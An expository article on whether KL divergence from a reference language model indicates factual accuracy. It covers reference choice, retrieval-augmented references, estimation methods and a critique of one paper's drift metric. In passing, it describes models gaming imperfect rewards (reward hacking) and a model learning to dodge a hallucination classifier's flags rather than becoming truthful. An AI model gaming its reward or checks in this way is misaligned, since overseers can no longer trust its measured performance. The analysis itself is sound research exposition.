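# KL Divergence from a Reference Model as a Proxy for Factual Accuracy

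## Reference models, KL divergence and factual accuracy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951, and developers now routinely use it in building large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. After changing a model by further training or compression, a developer computes how far its outputs have moved from those of the original, called the reference model. This divergence is the changed model's drift.

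KL divergence from a reference model is easy to compute, and it is easy to read a small value as a sign that the model has barely changed and its answers are probably still right. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) describes this habit among people choosing between compressed copies of a model, who use KL divergence as a substitute for scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Whether the inference is sound depends on exactly what KL divergence averages and what "right" means.

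### From next tokens to whole answers

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary based on the prefix, which is the prompt plus any text that follows it so far. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give 0.6 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "Sydney" and 0.1 to all other tokens combined. The software draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the prefix, and the model then computes a new distribution. The answer ends when the software draws a special end token.

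The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place:

p(answer | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × p(end | prompt, y₁ … yₙ)

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, including that of the end token. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and the end token then has probability 0.5, the whole answer has probability 0.36. Long answers have tiny probabilities (200 tokens at 0.9 each multiply to less than one in a billion), so people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

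This arithmetic doesn't depend on which answer is true. With a probability of 0.3 on "Sydney", the model will output the wrong city about three times in ten, but nothing in the distribution marks "Sydney" as wrong.

A reference model provides a second next-token distribution for the same prefix. It can be any fixed model with the same vocabulary. In Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models after their first, general stage, the reference is the strong general model from the previous stage of training, most often one that already follows instructions. For a compressed model, it is the uncompressed original. The two models are compared one prefix at a time, by giving both the same text and measuring how their next-token distributions differ.

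### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over every outcome y. For each outcome one takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, then averages these logarithms with P's probabilities as weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. Single terms can be negative, wherever P gives an outcome less probability than Q does.

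The order of the two distributions matters, because only the first one supplies the weights. Suppose that a model gives two possible tokens the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and the reference gives them (0.5, 0.5). With the model first, the formula yields

KL(model‖reference) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

and with the reference first,

KL(reference‖model) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

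The KL divergence is called reverse when the model comes first and forward when the reference comes first. The names come from training, where the reference is often the target that the model should imitate. KL divergence is asymmetric, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense, though Lambert notes that many practitioners call it one. A KL figure is ambiguous without its direction, because the two values above differ by almost 40 percent for the same pair of distributions.

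The two directions also respond to different changes. Reverse KL grows large when the model puts substantial probability on something that has very little under the reference, while forward KL grows large when the model puts very little on something that is likely under the reference. In the example, the model cut the second token's probability from 0.5 to 0.1. Forward KL weights that cut by the reference's 0.5, and reverse KL weights it by the model's own 0.1. If the model goes further, to (0.999, 0.001), forward KL climbs to 2.76 nats while reverse KL reaches only 0.69. Against this reference, reverse KL can never exceed ln 2, about 0.693, even if the model drops the second token entirely.

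When the two distributions nearly agree, the direction of the KL divergence hardly matters. For a model at (0.51, 0.49), both formulas give 0.0002 nats. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, a study of training one model to imitate another, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out that both directions also push the model the same way during training when it is close to the reference, and push it differently only once the distributions differ significantly.

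### From one token to a whole answer: the chain rule

So far the outcomes have been single tokens, and the result is a per-token drift. The same formula applies to whole answers, with P(y) and Q(y) as the products described above, and the result is then a sequence drift. The KL chain rule connects them. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) takes the general rule from Cover and Thomas's textbook on information theory: to compare two joint distributions, compare the first variable, then compare the second variable given the first, averaging over first values drawn from P. Repeating the step token by token gives

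KL(P‖Q) over answers = Σₜ E[ KL( P(· | prefixₜ) ‖ Q(· | prefixₜ) ) ]

where t counts the positions in the answer and E is the average over prefixes that P produces. In words, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) puts it for language models, sequence drift is the expected sum of the per-token drifts. The reason is the logarithm: the ratio of two products is a product of ratios, and its logarithm is a sum. Answers of different lengths cause no trouble if one counts the end token as part of the vocabulary, a device that *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) uses in deriving the rule for both directions.

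The direction therefore determines which model's text we average over, as well as which model's probabilities weight each token. Suppose the first token of a two-token answer is A or B, with the model at (0.9, 0.1) and the reference at (0.5, 0.5) as before. The two agree completely on the second token after A, but differ again by the same amounts after B. The reverse sequence drift is 0.368 + 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.405 nats, because the model rarely generates B. The forward sequence drift is 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.511 = 0.766 nats, because the reference generates B half the time.

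Many published numbers fit neither pattern. Zucchet and Linderman point out that one can choose the per-token formula and the source of the text independently. For their headline measurement, for example, Nikolić and colleagues compute per-token forward KL over WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that neither model wrote. The result is a valid average of per-token drift on encyclopedia prose, but it doesn't measure the sequence drift of the answers that users will get.

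KL values are also easy to misread because some are totals for a whole sequence and others are per token. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a drift of 8 nats over a 24-token continuation, or a third of a nat per token. People report only hundredths of a nat for compressed models, but a per-token drift of 0.01 nats adds up to 10 nats over a thousand-token answer.

A per-token average can also hide where in a response the change occurs. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning, position by position, on answers to competition mathematics problems. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions for one version and more than 98 percent for the other, so a small minority of tokens accounted for most of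 the difference. Sequence drift can't be computed exactly for real models, because the sum would run over infinitely many strings, so developers estimate it from samples.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and hallucination

Factual accuracy is the share of a model's answers, or of the claims within them, that are true. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right has an accuracy of 80 percent on those questions, and a generated biography with 18 true claims out of 20 has an accuracy of 90 percent. Calculating accuracy requires an answer key or a person to check the output, but it doesn't involve the reference model.

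An output is faithful if it agrees with the documents in the model's prompt, but those documents may be wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models summarize, gives the hypothetical example of a passage that says water has a smell. The summary "Water has a smell" is faithful to that passage but false. *FaithBench* would count "Water is odorless" as a hallucination, even though it is true, because it contradicts the passage.

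A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is either false or unsupported. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge of the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats hallucination only as the opposite of faithfulness, and adds that some researchers take the source document as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same for them. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers are still settling on categories, and the inconsistency makes benchmarks hard to compare. Anyone who reports a hallucination rate alongside a measure of drift should say whether the rate counts false statements, unsupported ones or both.

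### Where developers report drift

Drift numbers turn up in four settings, and people want them small for a different reason in each.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. A reward function scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since the reward is usually an imperfect measure of what people want, developers subtract a KL penalty from it to keep the model from moving toward answers for which the scores are unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β ln(π/ρ), where π and ρ are the probabilities that the model and its reference give to the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of this penalty over the model's own answers is β times the reverse KL. They wanted to stop the model from "drifting too far", partly to keep the reward valid and partly to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty has since become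 the most common protection against reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Even when training aims for truth, the KL penalty has a different purpose. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination, the reward depends on whether a check against retrieved documents finds any error in the response, while the KL penalty is meant to preserve the model's existing abilities.

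Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, often for one new task. Developers want the model to stay close to the original because a model that changes a lot tends to lose older skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the forward KL from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets on other tasks.

Quantization stores a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, at lower precision to save memory. The goal, as Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) put it in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, is a drop-in replacement, so a small drift from the original model is close to the definition of success. Cost is another reason to measure drift. Nikolić and colleagues report that volunteers and companies have published hundreds of quantized versions of a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and running a full benchmark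 on each would be expensive.

Some systems search for relevant documents and put them in the prompt. Their developers want little drift from the reference model because they take it as a sign that the answer keeps to those documents. Dwivedi and Mishra (2025), in *AutoRAG-LoRA*, use the frozen original model with the same documents as the reference and call the reverse KL from it "KL Drift". *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a related comparison, in which the reference sees a document and the trained copy does not. If the divergence is small, the copy behaves as though the document were in its prompt. At best, these numbers measure faithfulness to the documents. A model with low drift will tend to repeat a document's false claim, such as that water has a smell, and a frozen model can also misread its documents.

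In all four settings, people want small drift because they believe the reference has something worth keeping, whether coherent prose, old skills, familiar behavior or a sound reading of the documents. Staying close to the reference preserves accuracy only to the extent that the reference is already accurate, because drift is measured between two models without checking either against the world. Dutta and colleagues accordingly put KL divergence among "distance metrics" and accuracy among "capability metrics", and want compressed models judged on both. It is an open question when measured drift is evidence about accuracy, and what else one would have to know to use it that way.

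## Choosing the reference distribution

Drift depends on the reference as much as on the model, so the same output distribution can be almost identical to one reference and far from another. Suppose a fine-tuned model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" at 0.30, "Sydney" at 0.60 and all other tokens together at 0.10, so it usually names the wrong city. The table gives the model's reverse KL from three references, using invented probabilities and treating "other" as a single outcome.

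| Reference | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Other | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.377 |
| Instruction-tuned checkpoint | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Instruction-tuned checkpoint with a correct document in its prompt | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.613 |

The fine-tuned model and the instruction-tuned checkpoint make the same mistake, so the drift between them is close to zero. Drift from the base model is much larger, mainly because the base model often continues with something other than a city, such as "a" or "located". By the chain rule, 0.368 of the 0.377 nats come from the difference in how often the two models name a city, and only 0.009 from the choice between the two cities. Drift from the checkpoint when it is given the document is the largest, and it reflects the error because the document is correct.

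KL divergence from a reference model can't expose errors that the model and the reference share, so the choice of reference determines which errors go undetected.

### Earlier versions of the same model

A pretrained base model has been trained on a large body of text but not yet trained to follow instructions. Every later version descends from it, so it is a natural reference for comparing different ways of training the same model, or for measuring the combined effect of all later stages. A large drift from it isn't a bad sign in itself. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding correct final answers and the required format. The model's answers grew much longer, and its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

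Measuring drift from the base model misses any falsehood that the base model picked up from human text. Drift can also stay small while the model loses correct answers. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a problem where the base model needs at most six attempts, on average, to produce a best answer. They proved that a standard reinforcement learning method can push the probability of that answer almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising, even with a KL penalty toward the base model. The penalty has to be weak if the model is to improve much, and a weak penalty strongly opposes the loss only after most of the answer's probability is gone. The problem is artificial, with one prompt and a separate adjustable score for each answer, but simple arithmetic shows why reverse KL rises so little. If the base model gives an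 answer a probability of 1/6, a model that never gives that answer can have a reverse KL of just ln(6/5), or 0.18 nats.

In reinforcement learning, the usual reference is a later version, the instruction-tuned checkpoint. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as typically a frozen snapshot taken after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. Lambert explains that developers like this checkpoint's style and want to keep it. The checkpoint already answers questions in the right format, so the drift isolates what the latest stage of training changed. However, the reference also includes any problems that supervised fine-tuning introduced. If that stage taught the model a false claim, the drift still starts at zero, and training that corrects the claim will increase the drift. Using the reference also takes extra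 compute, because it has to process every answer the model generates during training.

For a quantized model, the full-precision original is the cleanest reference. The two models had the same training, so any drift comes from the compression or from numerical noise. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on failures in reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) recommends starting with this kind of comparison, measuring KL from the outputs at BF16 (a 16-bit number format), when a model's outputs change after someone speeds up the software that generates them. This is a good way to check whether the faster version still behaves like the slower one. However, it can't detect the original's mistakes, and if the compressed model happened to correct one, the correction would only register as drift.

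### References that move during training

The reference doesn't have to stay fixed for a whole training run. DeepSeek-AI trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the KL penalty always compared the model with a version of itself no more than 400 steps old. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of long training runs, reports replacing the reference and clearing the optimizer's stored state when training went wrong. In some runs the gains leveled off and the KL from the reference suddenly spiked, and in one the scores on programming problems fell sharply. At such a reset, the measured KL falls to zero even though the model itself hasn't changed.

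Small drifts between resets can add up to a large change. Suppose a model gives a false answer with probability 0.10 at the start, then 0.20, 0.35, 0.52 and 0.69 at four successive resets. The reverse KL from the previous reference is at most 0.061 nats at each reset, and the four values add up to 0.23 nats. But the final model's reverse KL from the starting model is 1.00 nats. KL divergences along a path don't sum to the divergence between its endpoints, so the drifts logged between resets aren't enough to calculate the total.

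Developers reset the reference because a fixed one limits how much the model can learn. Huang and colleagues show that a strong penalty for diverging from a recent version of the model keeps each round of training easy, while many rounds can still take the model far from where it began. They prove that, for certain simplified models, this approach avoids the collapse that can occur with a fixed reference.

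In theory, resetting the reference to the newly trained model has the same effect on the best attainable model as weakening the penalty. With reward r and penalty strength β, the best model reweights the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β). After i rounds of training and resetting, the factor is exp(i × r/β), the same as for a single round with penalty strength β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives this equivalence but finds that it doesn't hold in practice. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, a one-billion-parameter model with resets beat the comparison summaries 78.1 percent of the time, according to a separate reward model, against 62.2 percent with a fixed reference. No weaker fixed penalty matched the resets.

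That study also plots its scores against the KL from the initial model, which is sensible. A run that resets its reference model needs two KL measurements. The KL from the current reference describes the penalty, and the KL from a model that stays fixed throughout the run describes how far the trained model has moved.

### Human text and true answers

A corpus of human text can also serve as the reference. The forward KL then has a convenient form, which Lambert derives in explaining supervised fine-tuning:

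KL(corpus‖model) = cross-entropy − entropy of the corpus

The cross-entropy is the average of −ln p over the tokens in the corpus, where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. Anyone with access to these probabilities can compute it. The entropy depends only on the text, and nobody knows its value for natural language. We therefore can't compute the drift itself, but we can compute the difference in drift between two models on the same text, because the entropy cancels. If two versions of a model have cross-entropies of 2.10 and 2.05 nats per token, the second is closer to the corpus by exactly 0.05 nats per token. Reverse KL can't be compared this way, because that would require the probability of the model's own new sentences under the distribution that produced the corpus.

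Using the corpus itself as the reference tests whether the model predicts the words that people wrote. The WikiText measurement by Nikolić and colleagues is different because it uses the articles only to supply prefixes.

A corpus does not come from the model or its ancestors, so where its text is correct, it can expose errors they all share. Developers also use text to preserve a model's abilities. Lambert describes how OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, to repair losses on standard language benchmarks. But a model scores well against a corpus by predicting common statements, including common false ones. The score also weights every token equally, so a wrong date in a long article barely affects the average.

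Ideally the reference would be a distribution over true answers. In *Grounding the Ungrounded*, Sarkar and Das (2025) call this distribution g. It covers only verifiably correct outputs, and no model produces it. They treat g as an abstract object, and their hallucination score relies instead on a wider set of plausible outputs, which need not be verifiable. Under their definition, an output that is plausible but not grounded in fact doesn't count as a hallucination, so the score measures something looser than factual accuracy.

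Even if g were available, the reverse KL from it would be infinite for practically every model, because language models normally give every token some probability and so give some to false answers, to which g gives none. The forward KL would usually be finite. If "Canberra" is the only correct answer, g gives it a probability of 1, and the forward KL is −ln of the model's probability for "Canberra", or 1.20 nats for the model at the start of this section. But most questions have many correct answers in many wordings, and g would have to assign a probability to each. If g splits its probability equally between two correct wordings and the model uses them 90 and 10 percent of the time, the forward KL is 0.511 nats, although the model is never wrong.

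The nearest practical approach is to put the correct answer in the reference model's prompt. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a study of training one model on another's feedback, uses a reference prompted with both the problem and a known correct solution as a stress test. Divergence from such a reference may carry information about correctness, but measuring it requires a correct solution for every problem, and someone who has those solutions can grade the answers directly.

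### The same model with retrieved documents

Correct answers are rarely available, so many systems rely on retrieved documents instead, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A frozen copy of the model with those documents in its prompt can serve as the reference. Like the ideal reference, it can provide information the model lacks, but that information is only as reliable as the documents.

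A reference model that is given documents can be used in two ways. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) and *Doc-to-LoRA*, only the reference has the document, so before training the model will probably diverge substantially from the reference wherever the document matters. In AutoRAG-LoRA, by Dwivedi and Mishra, the model has the documents too, and the divergence is meant to measure how closely its answer follows them.

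AutoRAG-LoRA aims to reduce hallucination in a RAG system built on Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. It rewrites the user's question into a clearer prompt x′ and retrieves ten documents, D. A classifier then estimates the probability that the model's answer is a hallucination. When that probability is above 0.7, the system turns on LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices that change the model's behavior while its original weights stay frozen. The metric is

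KL Drift = Σ P_gen(y | x′, D) × ln( P_gen(y | x′, D) / P_ret(y | x′, D) )

where P_gen is the distribution of the system under test. For the reference, P_ret, Dwivedi and Mishra run the frozen Mistral-7B on the same prompt and documents with the adapters off. They call the result "a direct indicator" of adherence to the retrieved information. They use y for a whole response but build P_ret from probabilities over tokens, so it is unclear whether the reported values are per token or per response.

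Their results, from a benchmark of questions that invite false answers (TruthfulQA), include two versions of the system with a component removed:

| System | KL drift | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 0.78 | 35.4% |
| RAG with ordinary LoRA training | 0.61 | 26.1% |
| AutoRAG-LoRA | 0.42 | 18.9% |
| AutoRAG-LoRA without the KL term in training | 0.59 | 27.8% |
| AutoRAG-LoRA without prompt rewriting | 0.63 | 31.2% |

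As drift falls from 0.78 to 0.61 to 0.42, the hallucination rate falls from 35.4 to 26.1 to 18.9 percent. At first sight, this is good evidence for the metric.

The plain RAG baseline appears to be the frozen Mistral-7B with retrieved documents and no adapters, which is also how the reference is described. On identical inputs its drift should therefore be zero, but it is 0.78, the highest in the table. Training the adapters changes a copy of the frozen model, so on matched inputs the adapted model's drift should start at or near zero and can only rise from there. The baseline may have received the user's original question while the reference received the rewritten one, or the two may have had different documents. In either case, some of the 0.78 measures a difference in prompts. Dwivedi and Mishra do not explain the figure, and without an explanation it's hard to interpret any of the drifts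 in the table.

The variants also don't fall in exactly the same order on drift and hallucination. The version without the KL term has less drift than ordinary LoRA training (0.59 against 0.61) but more hallucination (27.8 percent against 26.1). This reversal shouldn't be given much weight, because Dwivedi and Mishra used only 100 to 200 samples from each dataset, and a gap of 1.7 percentage points is two to four answers. The gap between hallucination rates of 35.4 and 18.9 percent is too large for sampling alone to explain. Still, five averages from variants of one system can't establish that low drift predicts a true answer to a given question.

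A more serious problem is that neither column is independent of the training. AutoRAG-LoRA trains the model partly to reduce its KL from the reference, so lower drift partly just shows that the training worked as intended. The hallucination rate is the share of answers flagged by the system's own classifier, which also triggers the adapters and sorts training examples into grounded and hallucinated. About 70 percent of the classifier's training data consists of sound answers that software corrupted, for instance by swapping names or changing numbers, and the rest draws partly on TruthfulQA, the benchmark in the table. A model that learns to avoid the classifier's flags will have a low hallucination rate whether or not its answers are true. As a separate check, GPT-4 compared 200 pairs of answers and preferred AutoRAG-LoRA's to the base model's in 54.5 percent of them, a modest margin that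 measures preference rather than accuracy.

A retrieval-conditioned reference can still be a good choice, especially when the system has good documents and the aim is to follow them. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested Mistral-7B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. It answered 24.2 percent correctly without documents and 77.0 percent when its prompt included the right paragraph and some irrelevant ones. A system that stays close to this reference should inherit most of that improvement, but low drift would also preserve the reference's errors on the other 23 percent of questions.

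When someone asks what a contract or a company policy says, the answer should be faithful to the document even if the document is wrong. Jin and colleagues also gave the models documents with false answers and told them to follow the documents strictly. Mistral-7B gave the document's answer 96.0 percent of the time on the CounterFact benchmark but only 59.5 percent of the time on NQ-Swap. Anyone using such a reference to judge faithfulness should therefore first check how faithfully it follows documents of the relevant kind.

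### When the document is wrong

Dwivedi and Mishra acknowledge that their system assumes high-quality retrieval. Suppose the document in the opening example wrongly names Sydney as the capital, and the reference now gives "Canberra" 0.03, "Sydney" 0.95 and everything else 0.02. The drift of the mostly wrong model falls from 1.613 to 0.576 nats. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.03 has a drift of 3.18 nats, so the metric now ranks the accurate model far below the mostly wrong one.

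Real models follow false documents often enough for this to matter. Jin and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without a misleading document, and told the models that the context might be wrong and that the true answer should take priority. Mistral-7B's accuracy still fell from 73.0 to 11.4 percent on CounterFact and from 68.5 to 17.5 percent on NQ-Swap. Across five models and three such benchmarks, 57.9 percent of the answers repeated the document's false claim and 25.8 percent were correct. In many of these cases the model could answer correctly from memory, and adding the document made it a worse reference than the same model without it.

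A single altered passage can lead a model to repeat a false answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) took Wikipedia passages that answered a question and replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, such as one singer's name with another person's. He placed each altered passage among four that contained no answer and tested three small models, which were free to decline. Of the 2,350 answers they gave, 59.6 percent repeated the planted error, 36.2 percent were wrong in some other way and 4.3 percent were correct. The models could rarely answer the same questions from memory, so the result is better evidence that they rely on documents than that documents override what they know. When explicitly instructed to decline if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1 percent of questions when no passage contained an answer,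 but 41.6 percent when one passage contained a false answer. A reference built from such a model will usually decline if retrieval finds nothing useful, but will often answer if it finds something false.

Further training can make a model better than its reference at handling documents, and this improvement appears as drift. *HealthContradict* (2025), a test with conflicting medical documents, compares Meditron3-8B, a biomedical model, with Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the general model it was trained from. After an incorrect document, the general model abandoned a correct answer in 58.7 percent of cases and the biomedical model in 31.9 percent. After a correct document, the general model kept a wrong answer in 66.5 percent of cases and the biomedical model in 38.3 percent. If the general model were the reference, many of the biomedical model's departures from it would be improvements.

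Jin and colleagues also tested a correction that starts from the model's ordinary distribution with the documents in the prompt, which is what a retrieval-conditioned reference would use. It then shifts the probabilities toward the documents or toward the model's memory, depending on the user's instructions and on how confident the model is with each source. In some cases it substitutes the answer from memory. Any shift in the probabilities adds drift from that reference. The method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 11.4 to 47.8 percent on CounterFact, where the documents are false, but lowered it from 77.0 to 73.0 percent on SQuAD, where they are correct. Drift would be above zero in both cases, so telling the gain from the loss would require already knowing which documents were correct.

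## Computing the drift number

Anyone who measures drift has to choose which prompts to use, which text to score, which direction of the KL divergence to compute, how to handle a very large vocabulary, and how to average thousands of per-token values into one. Two people can make sensible choices for the same pair of models and get results that differ almost tenfold.

### Prompts and text

The prompts should resemble the model's intended use, because drift depends heavily on the kind of text. The newsletter localbench tests quantized models on about 250,000 tokens of coding, general chat, tool calling (in which the model operates other software), science, non-Latin scripts and long documents. oobabooga (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, put 87 copies of one model through this test. localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* covers 53 copies of an open Google model. For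 the 8-bit copy, measured against the 16-bit original, it gives these results on four of the six kinds of text:

| Text | Mean KL per token |
|---|---|
| Science | 0.069 |
| Tool calling | 0.078 |
| Non-Latin scripts | 0.222 |
| Long documents | 0.466 |

The same copy drifts almost seven times as far on long documents as on science, so any average depends on the share of tokens from each. The mean would be 0.109 if a tenth of the tokens came from long documents and the rest from science, and 0.268 if the shares were equal.

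How drift varies across kinds of text also depends on the model. Localbench's *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache* left the weights alone and compressed only the key-value cache, where a model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens. At the lower of the two precisions, Qwen 3.6 had a KL of 0.581 on long documents, 0.086 on tool calling, and near zero on everything else. Gemma 4 drifted on every kind of text. A test with short prompts would have missed most of the change in Qwen.

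Many published figures come from Wikipedia passages of about 2,048 tokens. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, which sets out the newsletter's method, gives this as the reason its own numbers are higher. Its inputs run to about 30,000 tokens and include the chat template, the markers and formatting that a chat model expects around each message. Wikipedia passages can themselves give higher numbers than short prompts. *Measuring model quantisation quality with KL divergence* (2026), a blog post on compressed Qwen models, reports a mean of about 0.0016 nats for an 8-bit copy on about 50 short prompts and 0.0139 on Wikipedia passages. Short prompts only test positions near the start of a text, where the 8-bit copy's predictions are mostly trivial.

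The text to score can come from the model (for reverse sequence drift), the reference (for forward) or a fixed corpus. A fixed corpus gives neither kind of sequence drift, but it takes less compute because no text has to be generated, and anyone can repeat the measurement on exactly the same tokens. However, it doesn't show how a model's error affects its later tokens. If a model writes a wrong name in its own answer, it predicts every later token from text that includes that name, whereas in a corpus measurement it always predicts from the corpus's text. For a model that will answer questions, it makes sense to measure reverse KL on the model's own answers to realistic questions, and to add a corpus figure for comparison with other people's results.

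### The exact sum and its shortcuts

For a single prefix, the KL divergence is a finite sum over the vocabulary, so software can compute it exactly. The software must give the second model the same token IDs that the first one used instead of tokenizing the text again. The blog post's software once retokenized the text, and differences in chat-template settings silently made the two inputs differ.

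The KL calculation also needs enough numerical precision. Many models run in 16-bit formats, and *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) finds that the standard KL function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can't measure the tiny gap between two runs of the same model when it calculates in 16 bits. Calculating in 32 bits from the same 16-bit outputs brought the result within 0.1 percent of the true value.

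Storing full distributions takes a lot of space. *Perplexity*, the documentation for a measuring tool in llama.cpp, a popular program for running quantized models, reports that the file of reference outputs for LLaMA 3 is 37 GiB on one standard Wikipedia test set. Many testers therefore keep only the most likely tokens at each position. They can't treat the rest as having zero probability, because a token on the first model's list but not the second's would put a zero in the denominator and make the KL infinite.

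One solution is to merge all the remaining tokens into a single "other" outcome. Merging can only hide differences, so the result is never higher than the exact KL. In the blog post, the shortfall for a 4-bit copy was 6.6 percent when keeping 64 tokens, 4.1 percent with 256 and 2.3 percent with 1,024. The ranking of the six copies stayed the same, and keeping 256 tokens shrank the file from 210 MB to 0.5 MB.

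localbench uses a different method. It sums over every token on either model's top-40 list, and a token missing from one list gets a stand-in value, the lowest log-probability on that list minus 2. This amounts to about 14 percent of the probability of the last token listed. The true value could be anywhere between zero and the full probability of that last token, so the stand-in can push the KL in either direction. localbench calls the error negligible because 40 tokens cover nearly all the probability. The 6.6 percent shortfall with 64 tokens is a reason to check this, at least when two copies have close scores.

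### Estimating KL from samples

The exact sum is impossible for whole answers, and in training it is often inconvenient even for single tokens, because the software may keep only the probability of the token it drew. The alternative is to draw outcomes from the model, score each one with both models, and average. For each outcome, let

r = reference probability / model probability.

Reverse KL is the average of −ln r over these outcomes, so the simplest estimator is

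k1 = −ln r.

The k1 estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible samples equals the KL. But k1 is negative whenever the drawn outcome is more probable under the reference than under the model, so a small sample can produce a negative estimate even though the KL is never negative.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, fixed this by adding a term that averages to zero. The average of r over the model's outcomes is the sum of model probability × (reference probability / model probability), which is just the sum of the reference's probabilities, or 1. So r − 1 averages to zero, and

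k3 = r − 1 − ln r

has the same average as k1. Since ln r never exceeds r − 1, k3 is never negative.

The remaining estimator is an approximation to k3. Write x for ln r, so that r = eˣ. When x is small, eˣ is close to 1 + x + x²/2, and k3 is then close to

k2 = (ln r)² / 2.

It is biased, because the approximation drops the higher powers of x.

In the earlier example, the model gives two tokens the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the reference gives them (0.5, 0.5). The model draws the first token 90 percent of the time, with r = 0.556, and the second 10 percent of the time, with r = 5.

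| Estimator | Value for first token | Value for second token | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.434 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.113 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.454 |

The true KL is 0.368 nats. k1 and k3 are right on average, while k2 is 23 percent too low on average but varies much less. k2 has the smallest typical error of the three with up to 46 draws. With more draws, its bias outweighs its lower variance, because extra draws reduce the variance but not the bias.

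k3 has a reputation for low variance, but here it varies slightly more than k1. The reputation comes from cases where the two distributions are close. For a model at (0.51, 0.49), the standard deviation of k1 is 100 times the KL itself, while that of k3 is less than 3 percent of it. Schulman compared two bell curves with a KL of 0.005 and found standard deviations of 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. At a KL of 0.5, the advantage had almost gone, with 2 for k1 and 1.7 for k3. He concluded that k3 seemed strictly better than k2, because it was unbiased and varied no more.

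Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, object that this doesn't hold in general, and that k3's variance can be infinite when the tails of the distributions differ. The problem arises when the model almost never produces an outcome to which the reference still assigns a high probability. If the model moves to (0.999, 0.001), then r for the second token is 500. The standard deviation of k3 rises to 15.6 nats, compared with 0.22 for k1, while the true KL is only 0.69. In 999 draws out of 1,000, k3 is 0.19, so a small sample will usually underestimate the drift by a lot.

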